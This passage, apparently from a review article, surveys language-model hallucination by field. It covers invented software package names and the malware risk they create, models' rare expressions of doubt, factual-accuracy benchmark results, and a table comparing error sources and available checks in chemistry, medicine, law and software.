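A registry lookup shows whether a package exists, but not whether it is safe or suitable. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries later removed. Within about six months, 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered, at least one of them for malware. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) therefore follow the lookup with a classifier that uses the package's name and registry details.

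Neither check would catch the error if the model doesn't name a package. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on requests involving plausible but nonexistent software. In 18% of the resulting hallucinations, the model wrote ordinary working code, whose packages may all be real, and attached the fictional name to it.

The same study gives some evidence on expressed doubt. Even the three models that hallucinated least included a warning in only 29% of their hallucinations, and the two oldest models did so in only 4%. Churilov generated one answer per prompt, so the data can't show whether invented package names vary across repeated answers to the same prompt. Checking names with a second model would be risky too, because different models often invent the same ones.

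### How the fields compare

Models tend to guess in every field. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 factual questions on subjects including health, law and software, and told them that declining was better than answering wrongly. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and about half incorrectly. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The leading models in the six subject areas came from three companies, so a model's good record in one field is weak evidence that it will do well in another.

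How well known a subject is may matter more than its field. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The training text may have contained enough about an obscure paper to prompt a guess. Hallucination did not clearly depend on the field in this test, which covered the arts, geography, history, research and science, but not medicine or law.

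| Field | Main source of error | Does uncertainty show it? | Is there a cheap, authoritative check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Missing facts about rare compounds, misread structures | Often for rare formulas, seldom for repeated errors | Yes for formulas, less so for measured properties |
| Physical constants | Few errors, some of them slips in writing the value | Polat and colleagues report no test | Yes, if the reference uses the right convention |
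| Isotope half-lives | Missing facts about exotic isotopes | Polat and colleagues report no test | Yes |
| Medical codes | Probably missing facts, plus confusion between coding systems | Born and colleagues report no test | Yes for existence, no for whether the code fits the patient |
| Clinical answers | Claims that the cited source doesn't support, misread images | Worse on specialist questions than on broader medical ones | No, someone has to read the source |
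| Law | Invented cases, real cases misapplied | Fairly well on multiple-choice questions, with no general comparison | Partly for existence, because free databases have gaps; no for support |
| Software | Naming patterns extended too far | Models seldom express doubt; Churilov didn't sample repeatedly | Yes for existence, no for safety or suitability |
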